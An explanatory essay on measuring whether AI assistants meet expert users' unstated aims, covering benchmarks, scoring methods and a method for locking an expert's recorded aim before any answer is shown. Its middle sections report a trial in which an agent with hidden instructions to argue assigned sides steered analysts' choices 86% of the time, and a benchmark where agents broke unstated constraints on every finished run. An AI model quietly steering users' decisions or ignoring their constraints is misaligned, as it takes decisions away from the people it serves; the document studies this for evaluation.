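# Measuring how well AI assistants serve the unstated aims of expert users

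## How a correct answer can miss what an expert wanted

Developers and researchers judge AI assistants mostly by whether their answers are correct. But a correct answer can still be useless to the person who asked, because people leave much of what they want out of their requests. Experts' requests are a good place to look for this problem, because their work has to meet standards that outsiders do not know and that experts seldom spell out.

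Staff at a child-welfare agency take calls about possible abuse or neglect and either open an investigation or screen the call out. Suppose the agency's statistician asks an assistant for a regression that uses what staff know at the time of a call to predict the chance that someone will report the child again. One answer fits the model to every past call, and another fits it only to the calls that staff screened out. Both programs run and use a standard method properly. But the agency will use the score to decide which calls it can safely screen out, so it needs the risk a child faces if nobody steps in. Many of the children in the full records got an investigation and services, and some did better because of it, so a model fitted to those records will rate similar children as safe.

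Suppose 100 past calls look alike on paper. Staff screened in 80, and 10% of those children came to the agency's notice again. They screened out the other 20, and 40% of those children did. The first model puts the risk for such a call at 16%, and the second puts it at 40%. The first estimates E[Y | X] and the second E[Y | X, T = 0], where X is the recorded facts, Y is the outcome and T is the intervention. The second figure is the one the agency needs, provided that staff choosing between calls that look alike did not act on something unrecorded that also affects the risk.

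Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, put requests of this kind to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without guidance in the prompt, none of the six models tested in August 2026 wrote code for the right quantity in the child-welfare setting. Five newer models, tested in September, did so in 23% of responses, compared with 2% in a healthcare version and 78% in an employment version. When the prompt named the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, the rate reached 99–100%. For the newer models, a plain description of the intervention and the intended use was nearly always enough, so the models could do the work but lacked its purpose. In 57% of the newer models' unguided child-welfare responses, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the code didn't fix it. A statistician would have to read the explanation, as well as run the code, to repair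 the error. Because the researchers set the target themselves, the figures describe what assistants do by default and don't measure how often working analysts end up with the wrong model.

The statistician's unspoken requirement is a *tacit intention*, which is a goal, constraint or standard that a user expects an answer to meet but does not state, either because it seems obvious or because it is hard to put into words. An *expert user* has deep knowledge of the task in hand, whatever their job title, so a surgeon with a question about tax is a novice. A *misread answer* passes the tests of correctness but fails to meet the user's aim in asking.

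*Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) defines an error of the third kind as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". In one of Kimball's cases, a researcher telephoned a statistician friend to ask how to test whether two correlations were equal, and the friend recommended the textbook method. That method requires independent correlations, but it later came out that these were not independent, because both involved the same variable and came from the same set of observations.

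### Four ways to miss the aim

The child-welfare case is an example of the *wrong goal*, where the answer serves a different purpose from the one the expert had in mind. Statistical requests are prone to this error because one word can refer to several tasks. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2011) observes that people commonly conflate modelling to explain causes with modelling to predict outcomes, although the choice affects every step of the work.

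With a *missed constraint*, the assistant does the right job in a way the expert would not allow. The statistician might get the right model, but built with a field that agency policy bars from screening decisions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how differently a missing goal and a missing constraint affect results. The study gave agents (assistants that act through software tools) 48 adapted computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions on a directory, and removed one kind of information at a time from the instructions. One check tested whether the agent finished the task, and another tested whether it followed the restrictions in the full instructions. Each row below covers 2,880 runs across five models and four sets of supporting software.

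| What the instructions contained | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An unstated goal mostly leads to unfinished work, which anyone can see. When a constraint is unstated, agents finish as often as before, but every finished run breaks a rule. That last result calls for some caution, because Huang and colleagues had stocked the test environments with tools that broke the rules and then removed the statement of the rules, so in some tasks an agent may have had no way to infer them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) addressed this objection with 205 simulated scenarios in which an agent could discover the unstated constraints by exploring. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of them in February 2026, and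 newer models may well do better.

A correct answer can have the *wrong level of detail* for its reader. A statistician who asks how to check a model's assumptions does not need three paragraphs on what a regression is. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. A language model rated the expertise of each user and of the answers on a five-step scale from novice to expert. Once the answers fell one step below the user, the estimated satisfaction score, which runs from −100 to 100, turned negative. The gap mattered for complex tasks (a correlation of −0.29) and hardly at all for simple ones (−0.04). This is weak evidence about experts, because the results are correlational, language models inferred both expertise and satisfaction from the conversation text, and only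 1.6% of users, or about 400 conversations, were rated as expert.

The last failure is a *judgement call* that the assistant makes differently from how the expert would. The expert may have a firm view on whether to drop incomplete records or fill in the missing values, or on which background variables belong in the model, even where the field allows several answers. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts received the same data, the same hypothesis and the same quantity to estimate, and chose their own approach to cleaning, missing values, adjustment and method. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, their conclusions varied about as widely as those of human teams in comparable studies. Yet 86% of the reports passed an independent AI review of their methods. The spread of conclusions also shifted with the choice of AI model and the persona in the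 prompt. A statistician can therefore receive a sound analysis whose conclusion is the opposite of the one their own choices would have produced.

Experts will not always object to an answer that misses what they wanted. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Herdağdelen and colleagues in which expert analysts followed their AI agents' randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices about outcome measures, comparison methods, target populations and weighting. If an evaluator only asks experts afterwards whether they agree with such a choice, some may say yes even though they would have chosen differently on their own.

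A plain error, such as an invented citation or a miscalculated average, is wrong whatever the user wanted. A knowledgeable reader can find it from the question and answer alone, but has to know the user's aim to recognize an answer that misreads it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) makes a related distinction between incorrect and incomplete answers, partly because an incomplete answer can still be right in outline and partly because the two call for different remedies. Errors and misreadings can overlap, however. The schema also has a category for misinterpreted questions that lead to incorrect answers, and a single response can both contain a false statement and miss the point. It still makes sense to record errors and misreadings separately, since an assistant would need better knowledge of the subject to avoid the first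 and better knowledge of the user to avoid the second.

Some developers already write these distinctions into their instructions. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith tell the model to attend to what the user is asking for, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", and to the deeper goals behind the request. They also tell it to respect the user's right to make their own decisions. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way the model disagrees with, the model may voice its concern but should try to fix the bug that way. Their list also includes "background desiderata", which are implicit standards, such as not switching to another programming language, that a user might not mention even when asked to articulate their final goals. This makes misread answers harder to measure. Askell and Carlsmith also warn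 against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

### Why experts leave things out

People sometimes leave out information for convenience. Kimball thought that a researcher might believe the statistician knew too little about the subject to follow a full explanation, might not have settled their own ideas yet, might know just enough statistics to feel able to frame the question, or might not want to take up the statistician's time. The same reasons can apply to someone typing a request to an assistant. These omissions are easy to fix because the person can supply the missing information when asked.

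Others are harder to recover. The philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argued that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", or, in the better-known wording of his book *The Tacit Dimension*, that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist keeps their balance without being able to explain how, and may even hold a mistaken theory of it. In his account, we know some things by attending to them, and others only by relying on them while we attend to something else. A doctor making a diagnosis attends to the disease and relies on many slight signs, which the doctor knows through what they add up to. Attending to the signs one at a time changes how they look and breaks up the whole. Textbooks list symptoms, but on Polanyi's view the list is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside.

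Polanyi thought such knowledge was partly accessible. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, though never all of them, and a learner still has to find the knack of combining them. Polanyi was writing about skill and recognition, so applying his point to requests is an inference, though it seems a fair one. An expert who can tell at a glance that an analysis is unacceptable may, much like the doctor, be unable to say in advance what would make it so.

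Researchers in surgical training have measured how much experts leave out when they teach. They use cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interview methods for drawing out the decisions behind the visible steps of a task. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared the teaching with a list of steps built with the help of three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge (10 of 14 items), 51% of the actions (14 of 27) and 73% of the decisions (3.6 of 5). In later interviews, the experts described 44% of the 46 steps unprompted and 66% with prompting, so they still omitted about a third of the steps when prompted.

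*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) had found much the same for an emergency shunt in the femoral artery. Surgeons who described the procedure without help omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. Both studies are very small. In the shunt study, four surgeons gave unaided descriptions and only one had the full interview, and the 73% in the airway study is based on a list of five decisions. Both studies also asked experts to explain a procedure for teaching, which gives them good reason to be complete. A hurried request to an assistant probably leaves out more, but neither study measured requests.

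The effect extends beyond manual skills. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, had researchers with different amounts of experience explain their thinking while they designed a simulated experiment and analysed the data. Their explanations were largely inaccurate, and errors occurred more often when the thinking was more abstract, as in sizing up a situation. This task is much closer to the statistician's position than surgery is, and the finding raises the further difficulty that an expert's description of what they want can be wrong as well as incomplete.

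### Helping when the goal is hidden

Computer scientists had a formal version of this problem before language models were widely used. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) treat the user's goal as the only thing the assistant cannot observe. The user picks a goal from a finite set, such as which folder to save a file in, and then the user and assistant take turns acting. The assistant infers which goal is likely from the state of the computer and every move the user makes. Fern and colleagues measure the assistant's performance by its regret, which is how far it falls short of an "oracle" assistant that knows the goal from the start.

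In a simplified version, the assistant offers one helpful action before each of the user's moves, and the user gains a point whenever the offer matches the move. An assistant that always offers the likeliest next move has an expected regret no greater than the entropy of the goals, a measure of how uncertain the goal is at the outset. This is easy to show when each goal fixes the user's moves. If the offer is wrong, the move the user actually made had a probability of at most one half, so seeing it at least doubles the probability of the true goal. The assistant therefore misses at most log₂(1/p) times when the true goal starts with probability p, which is three misses for a probability of 1/8 and about ten for 1/1,000. Even an assistant that makes every correct inference can miss more often on an unusual goal than on a common one.

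The guarantee depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the user works competently alone, so their actions give information about what they want. The second is that an unhelpful offer leaves the user no worse off. An answer that misreads what the expert wanted breaks the second assumption, because the expert spends time reading it and may act on it.

In that model, the user and the assistant also share one description of the task. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum, not knowing that the city has a metro. Every route the tourist can imagine crosses the river and passes through the centre, so the request mentions neither. The assistant has the metro map and plans a journey underground. If the tourist wanted to see the river, seeing it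 was an *implicit subgoal*, formally a state that every path to the goal must pass through in the user's picture of the task, though perhaps not in the assistant's. Their method collects these unavoidable states from all the pictures the user might plausibly hold and looks for a plan that covers them. If no plan covers them all, it asks the user which ones matter, choosing questions that minimise the expected cost of asking.

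The mechanism works whether the user knows less than the assistant, like the tourist, or more, as an expert may. A statistician trained to fit risk models only to untreated cases may never think to ask for this, because they see no other way to do the task. Tulli and colleagues also assume that a user can recognise a state they want even if they could not have listed all such states beforehand, which is close to what we would expect from Polanyi's account.

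### What the usual scores assume about the user

Evaluators often score assistants with tests that have a known answer. They run code against automated checks, compare a figure with a key, or inspect the final state of a computer, as Huang and colleagues did. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but evaluators who rely on them assume that they cover everything the user cares about. To an evaluator who checked only for completion, the agents in the table above would seem to do slightly better without the constraints than with them. Similarly, in practice, maintainers of software projects reject some AI-written code that passes all its tests.

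A *rubric* replaces the single right answer with a list of criteria, each met or not met. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, used rubrics on writing tasks drawn from a collection that 266 professionals in 25 fields had helped to create. They showed the assistant the objective and the input facts, and hid the procedure and the requirements for the output. With m items on the checklist,

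score = (number of items the answer meets) / m

The language model GPT-4o scored between 0.40 and 0.46 in the three reported subject areas when it wrote without asking questions. Its average score rose to 0.65 after a model trained to ask questions had gathered information from a simulated user, so the checklist scores reflect missing information. But a checklist can only include items that somebody was able to write. If an expert describes 44% of a procedure unprompted, a rubric built from that description will omit the rest. Weighting the items equally is also a problem, because an answer that meets nine items out of ten scores 0.9 even if missing the tenth makes it unusable.

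A *pairwise preference* is a judgement that one of two answers is better. It needs no list of criteria, so it can reflect standards that the judge could not have written down, but it relies on the judge wanting what the user wanted. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models. Three models all judged that 1,881 of the queries needed more context. For example, the right answer to "Is coffee good for you?" may depend on whether the person has high blood pressure. Judges who saw invented but plausible context agreed with one another more often, by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points for automated judges and 3 to 5 for people. They also relied less on surface features such as style, and the ranking of two models sometimes flipped. Because the contexts were invented, the study shows that a judge's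 verdict depends on what the judge thinks the user wants, but not which verdict the original users would have given.

To turn many such preferences into a ranking, evaluators commonly use the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each assistant one quality score and predicts who wins a comparison from the difference between scores. For assistants A and B with scores a and b,

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

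If a = 1 and b = 0, A should win 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%, of comparisons. Scores of 5 and 4 would give the same figure. In practice, the evaluator starts with the 73% win rate and infers a difference of about 1. That difference is the same whether every judge mildly prefers A or 73% of judges always prefer A and 27% always prefer B, so a ranking can hide a minority's consistent preference.

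## Recording the expert's aim before the answer is shown

To tell when an assistant has misread an expert's aim, an evaluator has to know what that aim was, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the expert. The timing of the question matters as much as the wording, because an expert who has just read a competent answer may describe the aim it serves instead of the original one. The evaluator will then count a misreading as a success. A *recorded aim* guards against this. It is a statement, written by the expert before seeing any answer, of what the answer is for and what would make it unusable.

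### What to ask, and in what order

The evaluator should start from real tasks whose results the expert will use or have to defend. With an invented task, the expert has to guess the purpose like anyone else, although such tasks are easier to collect. Upcoming tasks are better than finished ones, because someone who has already solved a problem may describe their solution as if it had been the aim all along. For the same reason, the expert should not have asked an assistant about the task yet.

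The expert first types the request as they would on a working day, then spends a quarter of an hour filling in the record, which means putting unstated requirements into words. If they filled in the record first, some of those requirements would slip into the request. The assistant would then get clearer instructions than it normally does, and the evaluation would understate the problem.

The expert then answers four questions. The first, "What is the answer for?", guards against mistaking the expert's goal. The second, "What would make it unusable even if it were correct?", brings out constraints. The third, "Which trade-offs matter, and which way would you go on each?", covers the judgement calls on which competent people differ. The fourth, "What would a colleague know that an outsider would not?", covers whatever seems too familiar to mention, including how much explanation the expert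 needs.

Beside each entry, the expert marks how firmly they hold it: firm, leaning or no view. "No view" has to be an acceptable answer, because people who feel obliged to fill every box will make up preferences, and the evaluator will then penalise the assistant for missing aims the expert didn't have.

The evaluator then saves the record with a time stamp where neither the evaluator nor the expert can edit it. The expert sees an answer only after the record is saved, and any later change goes into a separate log. Nobody who has seen the answer should ask the questions. The assistant under test shouldn't ask them either, because its follow-up questions could steer the expert towards its own approach.

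Here is an invented record for the child-welfare statistician.

| Question | The statistician's entry | How firmly held |
|---|---|---|
| The request, as typed | Fit a regression on what we know at the time of a call to predict whether someone reports the child again. | Not applicable |
| What is the answer for? | Supervisors will use the score to decide which calls they can safely screen out. I need the risk if we do nothing. | Firm |
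| What would make it unusable? | Using the family's benefit records, which our policy bars from screening. | Firm |
| | A model that I can't explain to a family's lawyer. | Firm |
| Which trade-offs matter? | I would rather send staff on ten unnecessary visits than miss one child in danger. | Firm |
| | With missing values, I usually fill them in and keep the record. | Leaning |
| | Ordinary or penalised regression. | No view |
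| What would a colleague know? | Calls before 2019 come from the old system, which counted siblings separately. | Firm |
| | I don't need the method explained. Code and a page of notes will do. | Firm |
| Locked | 9 March, 10.40, before the assistant ran | Not applicable |

Another statistician could use a short entry such as "I need the risk if we do nothing" to reject the model fitted to every past call and accept the one fitted to the calls that staff screened out. An entry such as "must be accurate" would not help them choose, because both models are accurate about something. The evaluator can ask the expert to describe an answer that each entry would exclude, and drop the entry if the expert can't think of one.

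### Forms, interviews and thinking aloud

A written form is the easiest way to collect all this. It takes perhaps 15 minutes, everyone answers the same questions, and nobody has to interpret a transcript. But people filling in a form leave out what they can't put into words and what doesn't occur to them. The surgeons in the airway study described about 50% more steps once an interviewer prompted them, which gives a rough idea of how much a form might miss.

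An expert who can't state a standard in general may well remember someone breaking it, so an interviewer can ask about past cases instead of principles. The interviewer asks about the last time someone handed over technically sound work that the expert couldn't use, how the expert could tell, and what the expert did about it. In Kimball's story of the two correlations, one question about where the numbers came from would probably have been enough.

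Each interview takes about an hour of two people's time, plus transcription, and it doesn't capture standards that nobody has broken yet. The interviewer can also suggest an aim the expert didn't have, for example by asking "I suppose you'd want the missing values filled in?" A fixed list of questions reduces that risk.

In a think-aloud session, the expert starts the task and talks while working. The evaluator notes what the expert does as well as what they say. If the statistician deletes a column without comment, the evaluator can ask about it later. This method has the best chance of catching the tacit knowledge Polanyi described. It also takes the most time, because a session lasts as long as the work it covers and someone has to turn the recording into entries.

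Talking while working can disturb the work, and Feldon found that researchers' explanations of their own thinking were largely inaccurate. What the expert deletes is therefore better evidence than what the expert says. Half an hour of work may also settle questions that were open when the expert typed the request, so the record should note how far the expert had got.

For most evaluations, it makes sense to give every expert the form, interview a random subset, and reserve think-aloud sessions for the few tasks where a misread answer would do serious damage. The interviews also show how much the forms miss. If the forms yield six entries on average and the interviews add three more, the forms capture at most two-thirds of what these experts wanted.

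### What happened when an agent argued for one side

The best evidence for locking the record of an expert's aim before showing the answer comes from a randomised trial that Anthropic published on 27 October 2026. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. They had 50 practitioners of causal inference (estimating the effects of actions) analyse a data set with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises the trial for general readers.

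The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40% of the members had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. It had set a threshold of a 3–4% gain in productivity but had not said how to measure productivity. Each analyst had to make four choices to produce an estimate, and any one of these choices could move the result by several percentage points, enough to cross the threshold.

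For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The researchers gave the agent its side in hidden instructions and told it to make the best honest case for that side, without inventing data or hiding unfavourable results. The agent could change its position if the data clearly went against it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned side.

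They chose that side 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes the options. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a sensational but detailed Chinese news report, gives the figure for each choice.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Went with the agent's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare | 92% |
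| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare enrolled farms with others, adjusting for differences | Compare changes before and after enrolment (difference-in-differences) | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only | 81% |

The agreement rate makes the agent look slightly more influential than it was, because some analysts would have picked the same option anyway. Let a be the share who chose the first option when the agent favoured it, and b the share who chose that same option when the agent favoured the other one. The effect of the agent's side is then a − b, which came to 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If the coin splits the analysts evenly,

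agreement = (a + (1 − b)) / 2 = 1/2 + (a − b) / 2 = 0.50 + 0.36 = 0.86

If no analyst chose against the agent just to oppose it, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice whatever the agent recommended, and the agent agreed with them by chance half the time.

According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one on 77% of the choices. Taking a side first did not protect analysts much. In the 38 cases where they had done so, they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed.

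According to 新智元, citing a post by Tamkin, one analyst had spent more than 40 minutes on the background material and written a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code and then argued against the plan on two points. The analyst typed, "Okay, let use you recomendation". The plan did not stop the analyst from changing course, but anyone who compares it with the finished report can see the change. A locked record of the expert's aim likewise lets an evaluator see whether the aim changed after the answer was shown.

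The agent also favoured one of the final recommendations, but its direct influence on that choice was weaker. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured stopping. Herdağdelen and colleagues' registered estimate of the effect was 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By that stage, the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so they had little left to decide.

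Most of the agent's influence had come earlier. In an exploratory analysis, the sides the coin had assigned on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An evaluator who recorded only the final recommendation would miss most of what the agent did, which is a good reason to have the expert list trade-offs separately from the purpose.

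Afterwards, the researchers asked the analysts to justify each choice without looking back at the conversation. Most remembered their choices correctly. But 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Analysts who had followed the AI agent on all four choices were also about as confident as those who had departed from it at least once. They averaged 71 and 73 respectively on a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (would stake their reputation on it). An article in The Transmitter describes a similar pattern without AI. Experienced estate agents anchored on manipulated listing prices as heavily as students did, but unlike the students, they mostly denied it.

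### How far to trust the trial

The researchers used one task with synthetic data, and they told the agent to take sides, which ordinary assistants are not instructed to do. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Someone working with their own data and answering to a board might resist more. But IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, though with 50 people only a large difference would have shown up.

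The researchers also registered their analysis plan late, after the first 17 participants had started, so they could have chosen the measures that looked best in the early data. This is a small concern for an effect of 72 points under random assignment, but a larger one for borderline results such as the 17 points on the recommendation.

The trial provides much weaker evidence on whether analysts do better work without an agent. Of the 61 people recruited, 11 chose to work alone. In a blind review, six of those 11 analyses had serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes alone and 65 with the agent. But working alone was not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in how seriously they took the task. With only 11 people working alone, their true error rate could also be anywhere from about 23%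 to 83%. The comparison is still a reason not to treat the trial as a case for banning agents, since a plain error can ruin an analysis as surely as an aim borrowed from the agent.

### Why approval afterwards is weak evidence

A separate coin flip decided which measure each analyst's agent favoured, and 92% of the analysts ended up with that measure. If an evaluator had skipped the record and only asked the analysts at the end whether they had measured productivity the way they wanted, most would presumably have said yes. The evaluator would then have concluded that roughly half of them wanted yield per hectare, that the rest wanted yield per unit of cost, and that the agent had served both groups well. Approval at the end may mean that the assistant understood the expert's aim from the start or that the expert adopted the assistant's aim, and the evaluator cannot tell which.

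An ordinary evaluation has no coin toss to reveal the problem. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The assistant would push every expert in the same direction, and their agreement with it and with one another would look like a consensus in the field.

None of this proves that the analysts gave in. Both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly, so an analyst with no view on weighting could reasonably hear a good case for one scheme and adopt it. It is also normal to repeat an argument later without saying where it came from, as people often do with things they heard from colleagues. Even plain deference could be sensible, given how few serious errors the analysts who used the agent made, although skill at writing code is a poor reason to trust an agent about what a board means by productivity. Herdağdelen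 and colleagues leave open whether the participants "were persuaded or went along".

If the coin had landed the other way, though, the agent would have argued the opposite case and, on average, persuaded the analysts just as often. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and on 39% of the choices the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts may have had good reasons for their choice without knowing what they would have chosen after hearing both sides.

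To separate persuasion from deference, an evaluator could keep the coin and also vary what comes with the recommendation. On some choices, the agent would state only its preference. On others, it would also make the case for its side, as in the trial. On the rest, it would give the best case for both sides and then its preference.

If the agent's reasons persuade experts, a preference stated without reasons should have little effect on their choices. The effect should also shrink when experts hear the reasons for both options, because people weighing the same reasons should reach the same choice whichever option the agent prefers. If experts are instead deferring to the agent, its preference should have about the same effect whether it gives no reasons, reasons for its preferred option, or reasons for both. For example, if a preference moved choices by 65 points without arguments and 72 with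 them, the arguments would account for only 7 of the 72 points.

A trial of the same size could not detect a difference that small. Fifty people making four choices each would provide 200 choices, or about 67 for each version. At agreement rates like those in the trial, the margin of error for the difference between two versions would be roughly 24 points, even if each person's four choices were independent.

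An easier test is to give the experts a similar task two weeks later, without the agent. Experts whom the agent persuaded should keep to the new choice and be able to say when it would be wrong, while those who only went along with it should tend to return to what they first recorded. Some experts should fill in the record twice with no agent in between, because people also change their minds on their own.

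### When there is no settled aim to record

A more basic objection is that there may be nothing to record. If the analysts had no opinion on weighting before the agent raised it, there was no aim for the agent to override, and analysts given a form that requires one will make one up. KIberblick notes that the researchers thought many participants had probably not formed a view by the time the agent spoke.

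Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give this idea a formal model, which they call CoPref, for co-constructed preferences. They use "expert" for someone whose preferences are already complete, which is a stricter sense than deep knowledge of a task, and they argue that most people using assistants are not experts in that sense. In their model, an item has a set of features F, and the user will be happiest with some target item x*. At turn t of the conversation, the user has preferences only about a subset of the features,

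Sₜ ⊆ F

and a user who is an expert in their sense has Sₜ = F from the start. Everyone else begins with a small S₁, which grows only when the assistant does the right thing for the feature in question. Some preferences, such as a price limit, need only a question. For others, the user has to see examples, because they know what they like when they see it. A third kind needs an explanation, since nobody can prefer one fabric to another without knowing how they differ. Economists call these *search*, *experience* and *credence* features. At the end, the user picks from the assistant's recommendations using only the preferences they have formed by then.

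Saracay and colleagues tested the idea with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten features. All of them asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. They differed in which features they needed examples for and which they needed explained.

The researchers then built a shopping test, CoShop, in which a language model plays the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences at the start. When it had up to five turns to help the user form them, the user chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models volunteered technical explanations, and none brought out more than 54% of the user's preferences. Newer models may do better, but the comparison shows that an assistant that is good at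 the task can still be poor at helping someone work out what they want.

These were shoppers, mostly simulated, so the numbers do not carry over to statisticians. But the three kinds of feature suggest what a recorded aim is likely to miss. A form works for preferences the expert can state when asked. For preferences the expert recognises only on seeing an unacceptable analysis, the interviewer can show two or three old analyses, none written by the assistant under test, and ask what is wrong with each. If the expert does not know enough to form a preference, the right entry is "no view", and a good assistant should help them towards a view.

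CoPref doesn't cover the most important case in Anthropic's trial. In its model, the target item exists from the start and the user only has to discover what they want, adding preferences but never revising them. The analysts in the trial faced choices with two defensible answers and perhaps no hidden preference to discover, and some of them reversed a choice. A record that allows only additions would miss those reversals, and a record that allows no changes would make every new idea from the assistant count as a failure.

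The log of changes is meant to deal with both. Each time the aim changes, the expert notes the old aim, the new one, what prompted the change and why, ideally before moving on to the next step. The statistician's log might look like this.

| Entry | Before | After | What prompted it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of regression | No view | Penalised | The assistant's explanation | It drops weak predictors, so I have fewer to explain to a lawyer. |
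| Missing values | Leaning towards filling them in | Drop the incomplete records | The assistant's argument, then a check of the data | Nearly all the gaps come from one office that used a different form. |
| Purpose of the score | Risk if we do nothing | Risk in past records | The code arrived that way | It seemed fine. |

The first change is the kind CoPref describes, and it counts in the assistant's favour. The second reverses a mild preference for a reason that the statistician checked and a colleague could check again. The third drops a firm entry for no reason, and could lead the agency to screen out children who are safe only when someone steps in.

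An evaluator should judge the answer against the locked record first, then against the amended one, and report both results. If the answer fails against the locked record but passes against the amended one, the evaluator can use the log to identify which change made the difference. If the expert gave no reason for a change, or only repeated the assistant's wording, the locked entry should remain the standard until the expert confirms the change later without the assistant.

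## Building test tasks with unstated requirements

An evaluator who has a record of the user's aim can judge one assistant's answer to one request. To compare several assistants, or successive versions of one, the evaluator needs a task that other people can rerun and score in the same way. Evaluators usually give the assistant only the request and withhold the rest of the record as *hidden requirements*, conditions that the request does not state but a good answer must meet.

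### From the record to a test

The evaluator should use the request exactly as the expert typed it, apart from names and other private details. Many benchmarks start from a complete specification and cut it down, so somebody has to guess what a user would leave out. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make that guess. Given the specification of a toy excavator for children over three, the model produced requests as vague as "I need something to keep him busy". Some shoppers do start that vaguely, but a statistician who wants a regression probably wouldn't.

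The firm entries in the record become the hidden requirements. An answer should not fail for going against a "leaning" entry, though the evaluator can still note whether the assistant followed it. Where the expert has no view, the assistant can choose freely.

Next, the evaluator has to make each requirement discoverable, or the test will reward lucky guesses. *π-Bench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long office and everyday tasks, includes only hidden requirements that an assistant can recover from earlier sessions, from files or by asking a well-aimed question.

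A test should include both unstated requirements that the software prompts for and ones it doesn't, since the first kind is easier to notice. *AmbiBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, gives the example of a McDonald's order. The app requires every customer to choose a drink, so an agent that doesn't know the customer wants a Coke Zero will learn that this detail is missing. Nothing on the screen prompts it to ask about ice. Similarly, a regression program requires an outcome variable but has no prompt about which past calls to leave out.

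Finally, each requirement needs a check that tests the result rather than the method, since there may be several valid ways to reach the right figure. Instead of requiring the statistician's code to drop every call that staff investigated, it is safer to plant the 100 look-alike calls from the earlier example in the data and see whether the model puts their risk near 40% or near 16%. The child-welfare record might become the following test.

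| Hidden requirement | Where the assistant can find it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risk if nobody steps in | A memo in which supervisors explain how they will use the score | The planted calls get a risk near 40% |
| No benefit records | The agency's policy, in the project folder | Scrambling the benefit columns leaves the predictions unchanged |
| Siblings counted separately before 2019 | The notes that come with the data | A planted family with two children counts once |
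| Code and a page of notes | The statistician's earlier requests | The notes fit on a page and don't explain regression |
| A model that the statistician can explain to a lawyer | Only by asking | A second statistician can list what raised a given family's score |
| Ten unnecessary visits are better than one missed child | Only by asking | Any cut-off the answer recommends is 9% or lower |

The 9% threshold comes from the expert's own trade-off. If missing a child in danger is as bad as making ten unnecessary visits, a visit is worthwhile whenever the risk p satisfies 10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11, about 9%.

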